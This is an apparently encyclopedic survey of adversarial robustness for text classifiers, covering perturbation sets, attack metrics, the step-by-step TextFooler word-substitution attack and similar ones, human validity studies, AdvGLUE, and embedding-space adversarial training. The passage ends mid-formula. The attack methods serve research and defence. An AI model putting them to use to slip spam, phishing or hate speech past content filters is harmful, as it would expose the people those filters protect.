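# Adversarial robustness training for text classifiers

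## How robustness to small text edits is defined and measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed list. Email services use classifiers to catch spam, and online platforms use them to flag toxic comments. Researchers often test them on film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. Such a network can be accurate on ordinary text and still change its answer when someone replaces a word with a near-synonym or mistypes a letter. Adversarial robustness training is a family of methods meant to prevent this.

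A network computes with numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and looks up an embedding for each one, a vector often of a few hundred numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. Further layers combine the embeddings. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained a very simple network of this kind, which averages the embeddings of all the words in a film review and passes the average through two small layers. A classifier outputs a score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. (With two classes, a single logit is enough, and its sign determines the label.) Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower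 the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability.

An adversarial perturbation is a small edit to an input, chosen to make the classifier err while the correct label stays the same. Changing a word changes an embedding, which shifts the logits, sometimes enough to change the predicted label. For example, one network that Jia and colleagues trained in the normal way correctly classified a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but classified it as positive when "found" was replaced with "discovered".

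Measured robustness depends heavily on how the word substitutions are chosen. In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) attacked BERT, Google's 2018 language model, on film reviews from IMDB. Their attack succeeded more than 89.7% of the time and altered 4.5 words on average. Random substitutions did far less harm. In more than 90% of the sampled neighbourhoods, a random variant still got the correct label with a probability above 0.9. Damaging edits are a small share of the possible ones, so an attacker has to search for them, and a test with random synonyms would mostly miss them.

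### Which edits count

A claim of robustness needs to specify which edits it covers. Researchers usually do this with a perturbation set, which contains every edited version of a text that the attacker may use. A classifier is robust on a text if it correctly labels every member of that text's set. A single misclassified member disproves robustness on that text, but proving it requires either checking every member or giving a mathematical argument that covers them all.

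For synonym swaps, Jia and colleagues give every position in the text its own list of allowed words. The list holds the original word and up to eight neighbours from an embedding space that pushes antonyms apart. A language model removes substitutes that would make the sentence much less probable. The perturbation set is every combination of choices from these lists, so its size is the product of their lengths. If each word in a 100-word text has eight substitutes, there are nine options per position and $9^{100}$ texts in the set, or about $10^{95}$. Many words in real texts have no close neighbour, but IMDB reviews still have a median of $10^{31}$ variants and a maximum of $10^{271}$. Checking every variant of the median review would take about 300 trillion years at a billion texts per second.

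If all neighbouring words had the same embedding, swapping them could not change a classifier's output, but the embeddings would be of little use for classifying sentiment. Jia and colleagues found that near-synonyms form long chains, so in a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 would share a single embedding, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Capping the number of swaps makes the problem more manageable. Yang and colleagues point out that for any fixed cap, the number of variants grows only polynomially with the text's length, so one can in principle try them all. In the 100-word example, a cap of two swaps leaves 317,601 texts, which a computer can check, but a cap of five leaves about 2.5 trillion.

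Typing errors need a different kind of perturbation set, because insertions and deletions change the length of the text. The standard measure is edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. For example, "terible" is one deletion away from "terrible". *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) defines the perturbation set as all texts within *k* character edits of the original. For a 200-character message in an alphabet of 70 symbols, nearly 28,000 texts are one edit away and hundreds of millions are two edits away.

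Edit distance can also be measured in whole words. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) count insertions, deletions and substitutions of tokens, and let the evaluator rule out any of the three operations. They also note that a guarantee for substitutions alone no longer applies once an attacker inserts a single word. Spammers have no reason to limit themselves to a list of synonyms, so choosing which edits to allow is partly a guess about what real attackers will do.

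### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training texts. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each example with the worst loss that an attacker could cause. They worked on images, but the formula carries over to text:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{x' \in B(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

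Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $x$ for a text, $y$ for its correct label, $B(x)$ for the perturbation set around $x$, and $L$ for the loss. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the variant in $B(x)$ on which the current network has the highest loss. The trainer solves the outer minimization by finding parameters that make even that loss low. Adversarial training alternates between these two steps. If the inner maximum is low enough for a given text, the network classifies every variant in $B(x)$ correctly.

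For images, the inner problem turned out to be workable. The perturbation set is usually a norm ball, such as all images whose pixels each differ from the original by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. Pixel values are continuous, so the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, take a step that raises the loss, move the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeat. Mądry and colleagues ran this procedure from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test images. The runs ended at different points with very similar losses. This suggests that a single run approximates the true maximum reasonably well, although there could still be a rare point with much higher loss that the procedure misses.

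The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) explains that text is discrete, so there is no direct gradient with respect to the input and no obvious norm for measuring the size of an edit. One can still compute a gradient with respect to the embeddings, but a step along it usually lands on a vector that doesn't correspond to any word. Moving to the nearest real word may undo the increase in loss or introduce a word with a different meaning.

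The lack of a norm may be the deeper difficulty. A tiny change to a pixel is invisible and doesn't alter what an image shows. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, contrast this with deleting a negation, a one-word edit that reverses the sentiment of a sentence. Distances between embeddings help only somewhat, because texts with similar embeddings can still differ in meaning.

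*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) proposes a list of constraints instead of a single distance, because two different texts are never indistinguishable. An edit may have to preserve meaning or grammar, keep most of the characters, or look unmodified to a reader. Which constraints apply depends on the attacker. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs good grammar, while readers of a pirated PDF may not care about visible edits.

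That leaves a slow search through discrete combinations. Jia and colleagues attacked a small network with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines a population of edited texts. It took over three hours for 1,000 film reviews, so one pass over a training set of 22,500 reviews would take nearly three days, and training needs many passes. They judged this kind of adversarial training too slow and did not attempt it. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) describes the usual ways to save time, such as adding adversarial texts to the training data or running the inner search among embeddings, where the result may not correspond to any real sentence.

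Robustness to norm-bounded perturbations, the image version of the problem, also remains largely unsolved, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They call it necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general.

### What the attacker knows

The difficulty of the search depends on what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has access to the whole model, including its parameters and gradients, and can use the gradients to rank the words most worth changing. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. *TextHacker* (2022) divides black-box attacks into those that use the model's scores and those that use only the predicted label.

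An attacker who can see the model's scores can remove each word in turn and note how far the probability of the correct label falls. For a 100-word text, this takes about 100 queries before the first substitution. If the model returns only labels, a small change gives the attacker no feedback unless it flips the label. Some attacks therefore replace many words at random until the label is wrong, then look for a version closer to the original on which it stays wrong. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) argues that the label-only setting is the realistic one. It also lists transfer attacks, in which the attacker fools a substitute model and tries the same text on the real target. *PivotAttack* (2026) compares several label-only attacks under a limit of 100 queries per text.

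A classifier that resists an attacker who sees only its predicted labels may still fail against one who can use its gradients, so robustness figures need to be reported with the attacker's access and query budget. A certificate is a proof that the label stays the same for every text in the perturbation set. It doesn't depend on the attacker's access or budget, because the set contains no successful attack to find.

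### The metrics

Suppose a test set has 100 texts, a classifier labels 92 of them correctly, and an attack then causes it to mislabel 69 of those 92. Clean accuracy, the share of unedited texts that the classifier labels correctly, is 92%. Accuracy under attack is 23%, because the classifier still labels 23 texts correctly. The attack success rate is 69 out of 92, or 75%.

If the attack skips texts the classifier already gets wrong, accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate. Wang and Lin warn against reporting robustness without clean accuracy, since a poor classifier can lose few correct answers because it had few to begin with. They also report the average number of queries an attack needs, as a measure of effort.

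Papers differ in how they compute the attack success rate. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) and *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) divide by the number of originally correct texts, as above. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides by the number of all test texts, which would give 69% instead of 75% in the example. The gap is small for a classifier with high clean accuracy, but it can still change the ranking of methods with close scores.

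True robust accuracy is the share of test texts for which the classifier is correct on every member of the perturbation set. Computing it by enumeration is infeasible for the reasons above, but two measurable quantities bound it. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because a text that an attack flips is not robust, while a text that survives may still have a counterexample that the search missed. Certified accuracy, the share of texts with a proof that the classifier is correct on the whole set, is a lower bound, because a proof method can fail on a robust text. If 15 of the 100 texts in the example were certified, true robust accuracy would be between 15% and 23%.

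The gap between the bounds can be small or large. Jia and colleagues trained a convolutional network on film reviews with a method designed to make certificates possible, and measured 75.0% accuracy under attack and 74.2% certified accuracy. The same kind of network, trained on extra copies of the reviews with random synonym swaps, scored 35.2% and 0.3%. Given only these figures, the second network could be robust on anywhere from almost none of the reviews to about a third of them.

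Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack only when both are measured on the same texts with the same perturbation set. If a certificate covers only substitutions and an attack also inserts words, accuracy under attack can fall below certified accuracy. Each certificate based on random sampling also holds only with high probability. Certified accuracy depends on the size of the perturbation set as well. On news articles, Abad Rocamora and colleagues obtained a certified accuracy of 38.80% for one character edit and 13.93% for two.

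Accuracy under attack also depends on how strong the attack is. Wang and Lin tested a BERT classifier with 91.54% clean accuracy on short film reviews. Its accuracy fell to 6.59% under one standard attack and 28.08% under another, giving attack success rates of about 93% and 69%. Both figures are valid because the two attacks allow different edits, but testing only with the milder one would have made the classifier look much more robust. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), which deals with models that rank or score texts, reports that robustness can also look misleadingly strong when the attacker gets too few search steps.

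### The assumption about labels

These measures all assume that no edit in the perturbation set changes the correct label. This is plausible but unproven for synonym lists, and human judges have to assess whether the edits made by actual attacks preserve meaning. Even an edit that preserves meaning can change the correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes a passage's correct label but not its meaning.

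Edit distance is harder to justify because a one-character edit can reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "The film is not good" becomes "The film is now good". A certificate at distance one for the first sentence would prove that the classifier wrongly gives both the same label. The min-max objective would even encourage this error by penalising the correct label for the second sentence. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), which studies the text encoders of image models, calls defining a valid set of edits a great challenge in the text domain. It forbids edits that produce a new English word, which excludes "now" but still allows "n0t".

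## Word-substitution attacks: TextFooler and the validity of its examples

Most papers on defences test them with the same few attacks. One of the most common is TextFooler, which swaps words for near-synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler and used it to cut BERT's accuracy to below 20% on five datasets. Other researchers later showed TextFooler's edits to human readers, who often disagreed that the meaning had stayed the same. If an edit also changes the correct label, the attack's success reflects a flaw in the test rather than a weakness in the classifier.

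### How TextFooler works

TextFooler is a black-box attack that uses the classifier's scores. It first ranks the words by how much deleting each one lowers the probability of the correct label. If a deletion changes the predicted label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability to that drop. It skips function words such as "the" and "when" because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

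It then works down the list, one word at a time:

1. It collects up to 50 substitutes, which are the word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space that pushes antonyms apart. Each must exceed a minimum cosine similarity, a measure of the angle between two vectors that equals 1 when they point the same way.
2. It discards substitutes with a different part of speech from the original word.
3. It puts each remaining substitute into the text and checks how similar the text is to the version before the swap. For this it uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that represents a whole sentence as one vector. Substitutes that lower the similarity too far drop out.
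4. It sends the remaining texts to the classifier. If any of them flips the label, TextFooler returns the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that lowers the correct label's probability most and moves on to the next word.

The attack fails if the list runs out first. Jin and colleagues ran it against BERT on 1,000 test texts from each dataset:

| Dataset | Average length (words) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
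|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence film reviews | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news detection | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

Much of the attack's success depends on the ranking. When Jin and colleagues picked the words at random and kept everything else the same, BERT's accuracy on the one-sentence reviews fell only to 68.3%. The ranking is also a weak point, because extreme confidence can mask the effect of a deletion even in a classifier that isn't robust.

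### The attacks that defence papers reuse

Six other attacks appear often in this literature, including the genetic attack that Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018. All six can run using only the model's output scores, although TextBugger also has a white-box version. They differ mainly in the edits they try and the limits they set.

| Attack | What it changes | Limits on the edits |
|---|---|---|
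| Genetic attack (2018) | Swaps words for neighbours in an embedding space, chosen by a genetic algorithm | Stricter word similarity than TextFooler |
| DeepWordBug (2018) | Misspells influential words | A few characters |
| TextBugger (2018) | Misspells influential words, for example by adding a space or using a lookalike character | One or two character edits per misspelt word |
| PWWS (2019) | Swaps words for synonyms in WordNet, a hand-built database of word meanings | None beyond WordNet itself |
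| BAE (2020) | Swaps words for one of BERT's top 50 guesses at a hidden word | Sentence similarity of at least 0.936 |
| BERT-Attack (2020) | Swaps words for one of BERT's top 48 guesses | Sentence similarity of at least 0.2, and at most 40% of words |

These limits make published success rates hard to compare. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for the genetic attack. Morris and colleagues then ran both search methods against BERT under TextFooler's limits. The genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of one-sentence film reviews and TextFooler's search on 91.1%, so TextFooler's earlier lead came from looser limits. However, TextFooler's search used 77 queries per text, while the genetic search used more than 3,200.

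Several of the same researchers released TextAttack, a Python library, in 2020. It builds each attack from interchangeable parts, which let Morris and colleagues combine one attack's search with another's limits. It also includes published attacks and trained classifiers to run them on, so researchers can test a new defence without reimplementing the attacks. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, took nine attacks and their target classifiers from the library for a study of human readers. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, tested a detector of adversarial texts on TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug, and generated most of the texts with TextAttack.

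The library's standard attacks date from before 2021, so a defence published in 2026 is often tested only against attacks that are at least six years old. Tuck and Verma mention Charmer, a 2024 character-level attack with high success rates against both BERT and large language models, but do not test it. Attacks with the same name can also differ between libraries. BERT-Attack may have to consider more than five million combinations to replace a single word that the tokeniser splits into four pieces, so Tuck and Verma used another library's version, which swaps whole words.

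### Do the edits preserve meaning?

Jin and colleagues had people check TextFooler's examples. Judges labelled a shuffled mix of 100 film-review sentences and their altered versions, and the labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time. Judges also compared each altered sentence with its original and scored the pair as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average score was 0.91.

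Morris and colleagues suspected that people call two sentences similar because they share most of their words, so they asked people instead whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale of 1 to 5 where 4 means "agree". TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. In one review, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The attack counted as a success because BERT classified the new version as negative, but many readers would also consider it negative.

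Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, tested whether individual word swaps preserve meaning. They ran TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE against BERT on AG News and on Yelp reviews of under 80 words. They then showed crowdworkers 100 swaps from each attack, with the changed word highlighted in an 11-word window. Workers rated how far they agreed that the swap preserved the meaning, on a scale of 1 to 7 where 5 means "somewhat agree". Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps averaged above 5, compared with 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE. The low scores for the two BERT-based attacks make sense, since BERT predicts words that fit the context, and "good" and "terrible" fit many of the same contexts.

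An attack usually changes several words, and Hauser and colleagues count it as valid only if every swap is acceptable. They estimated the share of valid attacks as

$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_{i} p(i)\, q^{\,i}$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words and $q$ is the share of acceptable swaps. With $q = 0.24$, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid, but for three words the chance is only 1.4%. The formula gives about 4% valid attacks for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE. This is the source of the claim that 96–99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning.

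The estimate is uncertain because the workers never judged a complete altered text and the formula treats the swaps within a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and argue that the estimate is, if anything, too high, since readers who see several changes together are less likely to accept the result. However, acceptable swaps may cluster in the same texts. If 24% of texts contained only acceptable swaps and the rest contained none, 24% of attacks would be valid however many words they changed. The ratings of single swaps are stronger evidence, and they are poor for all four attacks.

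Hauser and colleagues also found that TextFooler compares each new text with the previous version instead of the original, which lets many small changes add up to a large one. When they made it compare with the original, its success rate against an undefended BERT fell from 85% to 25% on AG News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp. The similarity cut-off for words also matters. Jin and colleagues give it as 0.7, but Morris and colleagues list it as 0.5, as do Hauser and colleagues, and the lower value allows many more substitutes that are less similar to the original word.

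### A defence made of random swaps

If the attacks mostly work by feeding BERT strange text, training it on similarly strange text should stop many of them. Hauser and colleagues tested this with data augmentation, adding altered copies of the training texts. For each batch, they used gradients to find the most influential 40% of words and replaced them with random neighbours from the embedding space, favouring less similar ones. This procedure never runs an attack, so it is much faster than adversarial training. On AG News it took five and a half hours, while adversarial training with examples generated during training took 160 hours.

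Augmentation cut TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Adversarial training cut the rate to 34.5% on AG News but only to 59.5% on Yelp, where Hauser and colleagues stopped the run early for lack of computing power.

They then added a post-processing step that makes eight copies of each incoming text, replaces 40% of the words in each copy with random neighbours, adds up the logits across the copies and picks the class with the highest total. An adversarial text depends on particular words, and the random swaps remove many of them. With both steps in place, TextFooler succeeded on 3.9% of AG News texts and 4.4% of Yelp reviews, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

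The success rates for PWWS and BERT-Attack also ended below 5%, but the defence accounts for less of the drop. Hauser and colleagues had restricted both attacks to words with a cosine similarity above 0.5. On AG News, that restriction alone reduced the success rate of PWWS from 65% to 16% and of BERT-Attack from 79% to 21%.

A more serious problem is that Hauser and colleagues never attacked the complete system. They searched for texts that fooled the classifier without the vote, then checked how many of those texts the vote corrected. A real attacker would query the deployed system and keep searching until the vote itself was wrong. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect that such an attack would still be hard because the random copies make the scores less informative, but they didn't test it. The figures below 5% therefore show only that the vote corrects texts built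 to fool the classifier alone, which is a much weaker claim than robustness.

### What survives if most examples are invalid

Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of "valid". Hauser and colleagues require every swap to preserve meaning, but an adversarial perturbation only has to keep the correct label the same. Replacing "excellent" with "decent" in a review changes its meaning, but the review is still positive.

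Dyrmishi and colleagues asked 378 people to judge the sentiment of film and service reviews, some original and some altered by attacks that had fooled DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. People gave the correct label to 88.8% of the originals and 85.9% of TextFooler's texts, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of TextFooler's successes on reviews therefore seem to be genuine errors by the classifier, even where the wording has drifted from the original. People's accuracy was lower on texts from PWWS (74.8%), BERT-Attack (71.1%) and BAE (55.4%, close to chance).

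This suggests a rough correction to the original results. TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy on one-sentence film reviews by 74.5 percentage points. If 14% of the successful attacks were invalid, BERT's accuracy under attack would be about 22% instead of 11.5%. This estimate combines two experiments that used different models and texts, but the invalid share would have to be several times larger for BERT to look robust to TextFooler's attacks.

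TextFooler fools BERT far less often when its edits must meet stricter standards. Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose stricter similarity cut-offs, 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker. TextFooler's success rate against BERT then fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp. Hauser and colleagues tried cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.9, and the attack still succeeded on 7.5% of AG News texts and 11.1% of Yelp reviews. They also point out that workers accepted some swaps with lower similarity scores, which strict cut-offs exclude. The true success rate for meaning-preserving edits may therefore be higher, and a better search could raise it further. These results don't establish that BERT is robust, but a failure rate of nine reviews in ten is a poor description of how it handles ordinary synonyms.

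Comparisons between defences are also open to doubt. On AG News, the words that TextFooler removed appeared a median of 736 times in the training data, while the words it inserted appeared a median of only 18 times. A defence can therefore score well by handling rare words better, without improving on the synonyms people normally use. Such a defence is still useful for a spam filter, because spammers can use rare words too, but its score is weaker evidence of robustness to paraphrase.

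The best defence of the attacks is that awkward wording may not matter as long as the text does the attacker's job. Dyrmishi and colleagues answer that spam, phishing and hate speech must still work on a human reader after passing the filter. Their participants identified 60.3% of the altered texts as changed by a computer. How much this matters depends on the use, since clumsy wording may stop a phishing email from fooling its victim, but an insult can still offend despite a good deal of bad grammar.

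Training on these examples has had mixed results. Jin and colleagues added TextFooler's successful examples to the training data for film reviews, and BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues tried the same with examples from both TextFooler and their stricter version of it, and found no significant change in robustness.

### AdvGLUE, a test set filtered by people

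Another response to invalid examples is to have people remove them. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents AdvGLUE, a benchmark built this way. It adapts five tasks from GLUE, a widely used collection of English-language tests. One task is classifying sentiment, one is detecting duplicate questions, and three involve judging whether one sentence follows from or answers another. The 4,978 test items come from 14 attack methods. Some change words, as TextFooler and TextBugger do, while others rephrase sentences, append distracting text or draw on examples that people wrote.

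Wang and colleagues generated the word-level examples against BERT, RoBERTa (a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT) and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They kept an example only if it fooled all three and changed no more than 15% of the words. Five annotators then labelled each remaining example, and at least four had to choose the original label.

About 90% of the successful attacks failed at some stage of this process. Wang and colleagues' own breakdown doesn't support their summary that around 90% of examples change the meaning or mislead annotators. Of TextFooler's successful attacks on sentiment, 63.6% were removed because they did not fool all three models and 11.1% because they changed too many words. Annotators saw only the remaining quarter and rejected 63% of it. They rejected only about 22% of the TextBugger sentiment examples that reached them, probably because readers can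 mentally correct a typo.

TextFooler's 63% rejection rate is still far higher than Dyrmishi and colleagues' result would suggest, partly because acceptance required four votes out of five. The transfer filter may also raise the rate, since edits that really change the sentiment are likely to change every model's answer and so will be over-represented among the texts that reach the annotators.

Models from 2021 did badly on the remaining examples. BERT-large scored 93.2% on ordinary sentiment examples and 33.0% on AdvGLUE's, while RoBERTa fell from 96.0% to 58.5%. Microsoft's DeBERTa had the best average over all five tasks, at 60.9%. Robust training helped only a little. RoBERTa averaged 50.2% with normal training, 50.5% with FreeLB (a form of adversarial training on embeddings), and 53.7% with SMART (a related method). BERT's scores were very low partly because every word-level example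 had already fooled another copy of BERT.

Researchers still use examples from word-substitution attacks to test large language models. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed language models, measures the drop in accuracy from ordinary GLUE texts to AdvGLUE++, a later dataset made with TextFooler, TextBugger and a third word-substitution attack. Measuring the drop is sensible because the tasks differ in difficulty. AdvGLUE's qualified annotators averaged 89.2% on ordinary sentiment examples but 80.4% on one of the inference tasks.

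For newer models, the robustness leaderboard in *aiXamine* (2026) gives ten scores per model. OpenAI's GPT-5 averages 71.6%, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B 69.8% and Anthropic's Claude-4.5 61.6%. Five of the ten scores are consistent with the sizes of AdvGLUE's public development sets, so they are probably AdvGLUE results. On those five, GPT-5 averages 79.2% and Claude-4.5 72.1%, well above the best score in 2021, 60.9%. The comparison is loose, because the 2021 scores come from a hidden test set, while the development sets have been public for years and may be in the newer models' training data. AdvGLUE's word edits were also selected because they fooled BERT and RoBERTa. An attack that queried GPT-5 directly could lower its accuracy further, as could the optimised suffixes that researchers now use against larger models.

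## Adversarial training on perturbed word embeddings

The simplest way to train against attacks is adversarial data augmentation, which adds texts that fooled a trained classifier to the training data, as Jin and colleagues did with TextFooler's examples. The added texts can become outdated, because they stay fixed while training changes which edits fool the classifier. They also cover only a tiny share of the perturbation set. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared eleven defences for BERT. Augmentation raised accuracy under TextFooler from 19.1% to 38.6% on AG News, but accuracy under BERT-Attack on IMDB rose only from 5.8% to 7.4%.

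Adversarial training attacks the current network at every update, so it doesn't rely on stale examples made for an earlier version. Searching through real words is usually too slow to repeat at every update, so most methods perturb the word embeddings instead.

### One step along the gradient

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, brought this idea to text. They joined the embeddings of all the words in a text into one long vector $s$ and looked for the perturbation $r$, of length at most $\varepsilon$, that raises the loss most. Finding it exactly is infeasible for a neural network, so they treated the loss as a straight slope around $s$. On a slope, the best move is to go as far as allowed in the steepest direction:

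$$r = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_s L(\theta, s, y)$$

For example, suppose the text is one word with a two-number embedding, the gradient $g$ is (3, 4) and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. The gradient has length 5, so $r$ is (0.3, 0.4), and the loss should rise by about 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The network then trains on the sum of the ordinary loss and the loss at $s + r$.

A network could make a perturbation of length 0.5 negligible by learning very large embeddings. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by rescaling the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance.

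On IMDB, this training cut the error rate on unedited reviews from 7.39% to 6.21%, while random noise on the embeddings cut it only to 7.20%. This is expected because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient. An average IMDB review had 239 words with 256 numbers each, or about 61,000 dimensions, so a random perturbation typically changes the loss about 250 times less than an adversarial one of the same length. A variant called virtual adversarial training needs no labels because it penalises any change the perturbation causes in the predicted probabilities. It could therefore also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews, and it reached an error rate of 5.91%.

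The training also changed the embeddings. "Bad" was normally the third-nearest neighbour of "good", since the two words fit the same sentences, but after adversarial training it was the 19th.

### Points that are not words

Miyato and colleagues proposed their method purely as regularisation, meaning a way to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely, and not as a defence. An attacker who can only type words has almost no chance of producing the vector $s + r$, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words occupies only 50,000 points in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

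*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) interprets the same fact more favourably. It calls an attacker who perturbs embeddings strictly stronger than one who edits text, because the first can make changes that the second cannot. This holds only if the allowed region is large enough to contain the words that the text attacker would substitute. If the nearest synonym is at distance 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, training covers many points that no text edit can produce but misses the synonym that an attacker would use. Training may still help, because a network whose output changes slowly around a word may also change less between that word and its neighbours, but this is not guaranteed.

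### Several steps: PGD and FreeLB

A single step relies on the slope staying the same, which it rarely does over any distance. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the repeated-step procedure that Mądry and colleagues used for images, corrects for this. Zhu and colleagues write the update for text as

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\lVert\delta\rVert_F \le \varepsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\lVert g(\delta_t)\rVert_F}\right)$$

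Here $\delta_t$ is the perturbation after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $g(\delta_t)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation. The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and $\Pi$ projects the perturbation back into the ball of radius $\varepsilon$.

In the example above, with a step size of 0.3 and a starting point of zero, the first gradient, (3, 4), gives a perturbation of (0.18, 0.24). If the gradient at that point is (4, 3), the second step leads to (0.42, 0.42), which has length 0.59. This exceeds 0.5, so the projection scales it back to about (0.35, 0.35).

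Every PGD step needs a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. Ordinary training needs one pair of passes per update, so PGD with many steps can take ten times as long. Each backward pass can also compute the gradient for the network's parameters with almost no extra work, but PGD discards those gradients at every point except the last.

FreeLB keeps them. For each batch of texts it works as follows:

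1. It starts from a small random perturbation $\delta_0$.
2. It runs one forward and one backward pass, which give the gradient for the parameters and the gradient for the perturbation.
3. It adds the parameter gradient, divided by the number of steps $K$, to a running total. It then moves the perturbation uphill with the PGD update.
4. After $K$ rounds of steps 2 and 3, it updates the parameters once, using the total.

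The parameter update, with learning rate $\tau$, is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\,y\big)$$

where $X$ holds the text's embeddings and $f_\theta$ is the network. The effect is the same as training on a batch $K$ times larger, in which each text appears with $K$ different perturbations. An earlier shortcut, FreeAT, updates the parameters at every step instead. Each new perturbation then targets parameters that have already changed, a problem that FreeLB avoids by waiting.

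Dropout causes a similar problem. It switches off random parts of the network during training, and if those parts differ at each step, each step attacks a slightly different network. Zhu and colleagues kept the same parts switched off for all $K$ steps. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, this raised RoBERTa-large's score from 69.3 to 71.1, compared with 67.6 for ordinary training.

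FreeLB was designed to improve accuracy on ordinary text, and it raised BERT-base's overall GLUE score from 78.3 to 79.4. To measure robustness, Zhu and colleagues searched a small ball around each text's embeddings for the largest increase in loss. On CoLA, the median increase was 0.00014 with FreeLB, 0.00061 with ordinary training and 0.0128 with PGD, so FreeLB gave a flatter loss near the training texts. They did not test attacks that edit words, and a flat loss within a small ball is weak evidence of robustness to whole-word swaps.

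### Staying between synonyms: ASCC and DNE

A ball takes no account of where the synonyms are. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, replaced it with a convex hull, the smallest region without dents or gaps that contains all of a word's allowed substitutes. For two substitutes and the original word, the hull is a triangle. Every point in it is a weighted average of the corners. For the word $x_i$ with $T$ allowed choices, counting itself, the perturbed embedding is

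$$\hat v(x_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad w_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_{ij}=1$$

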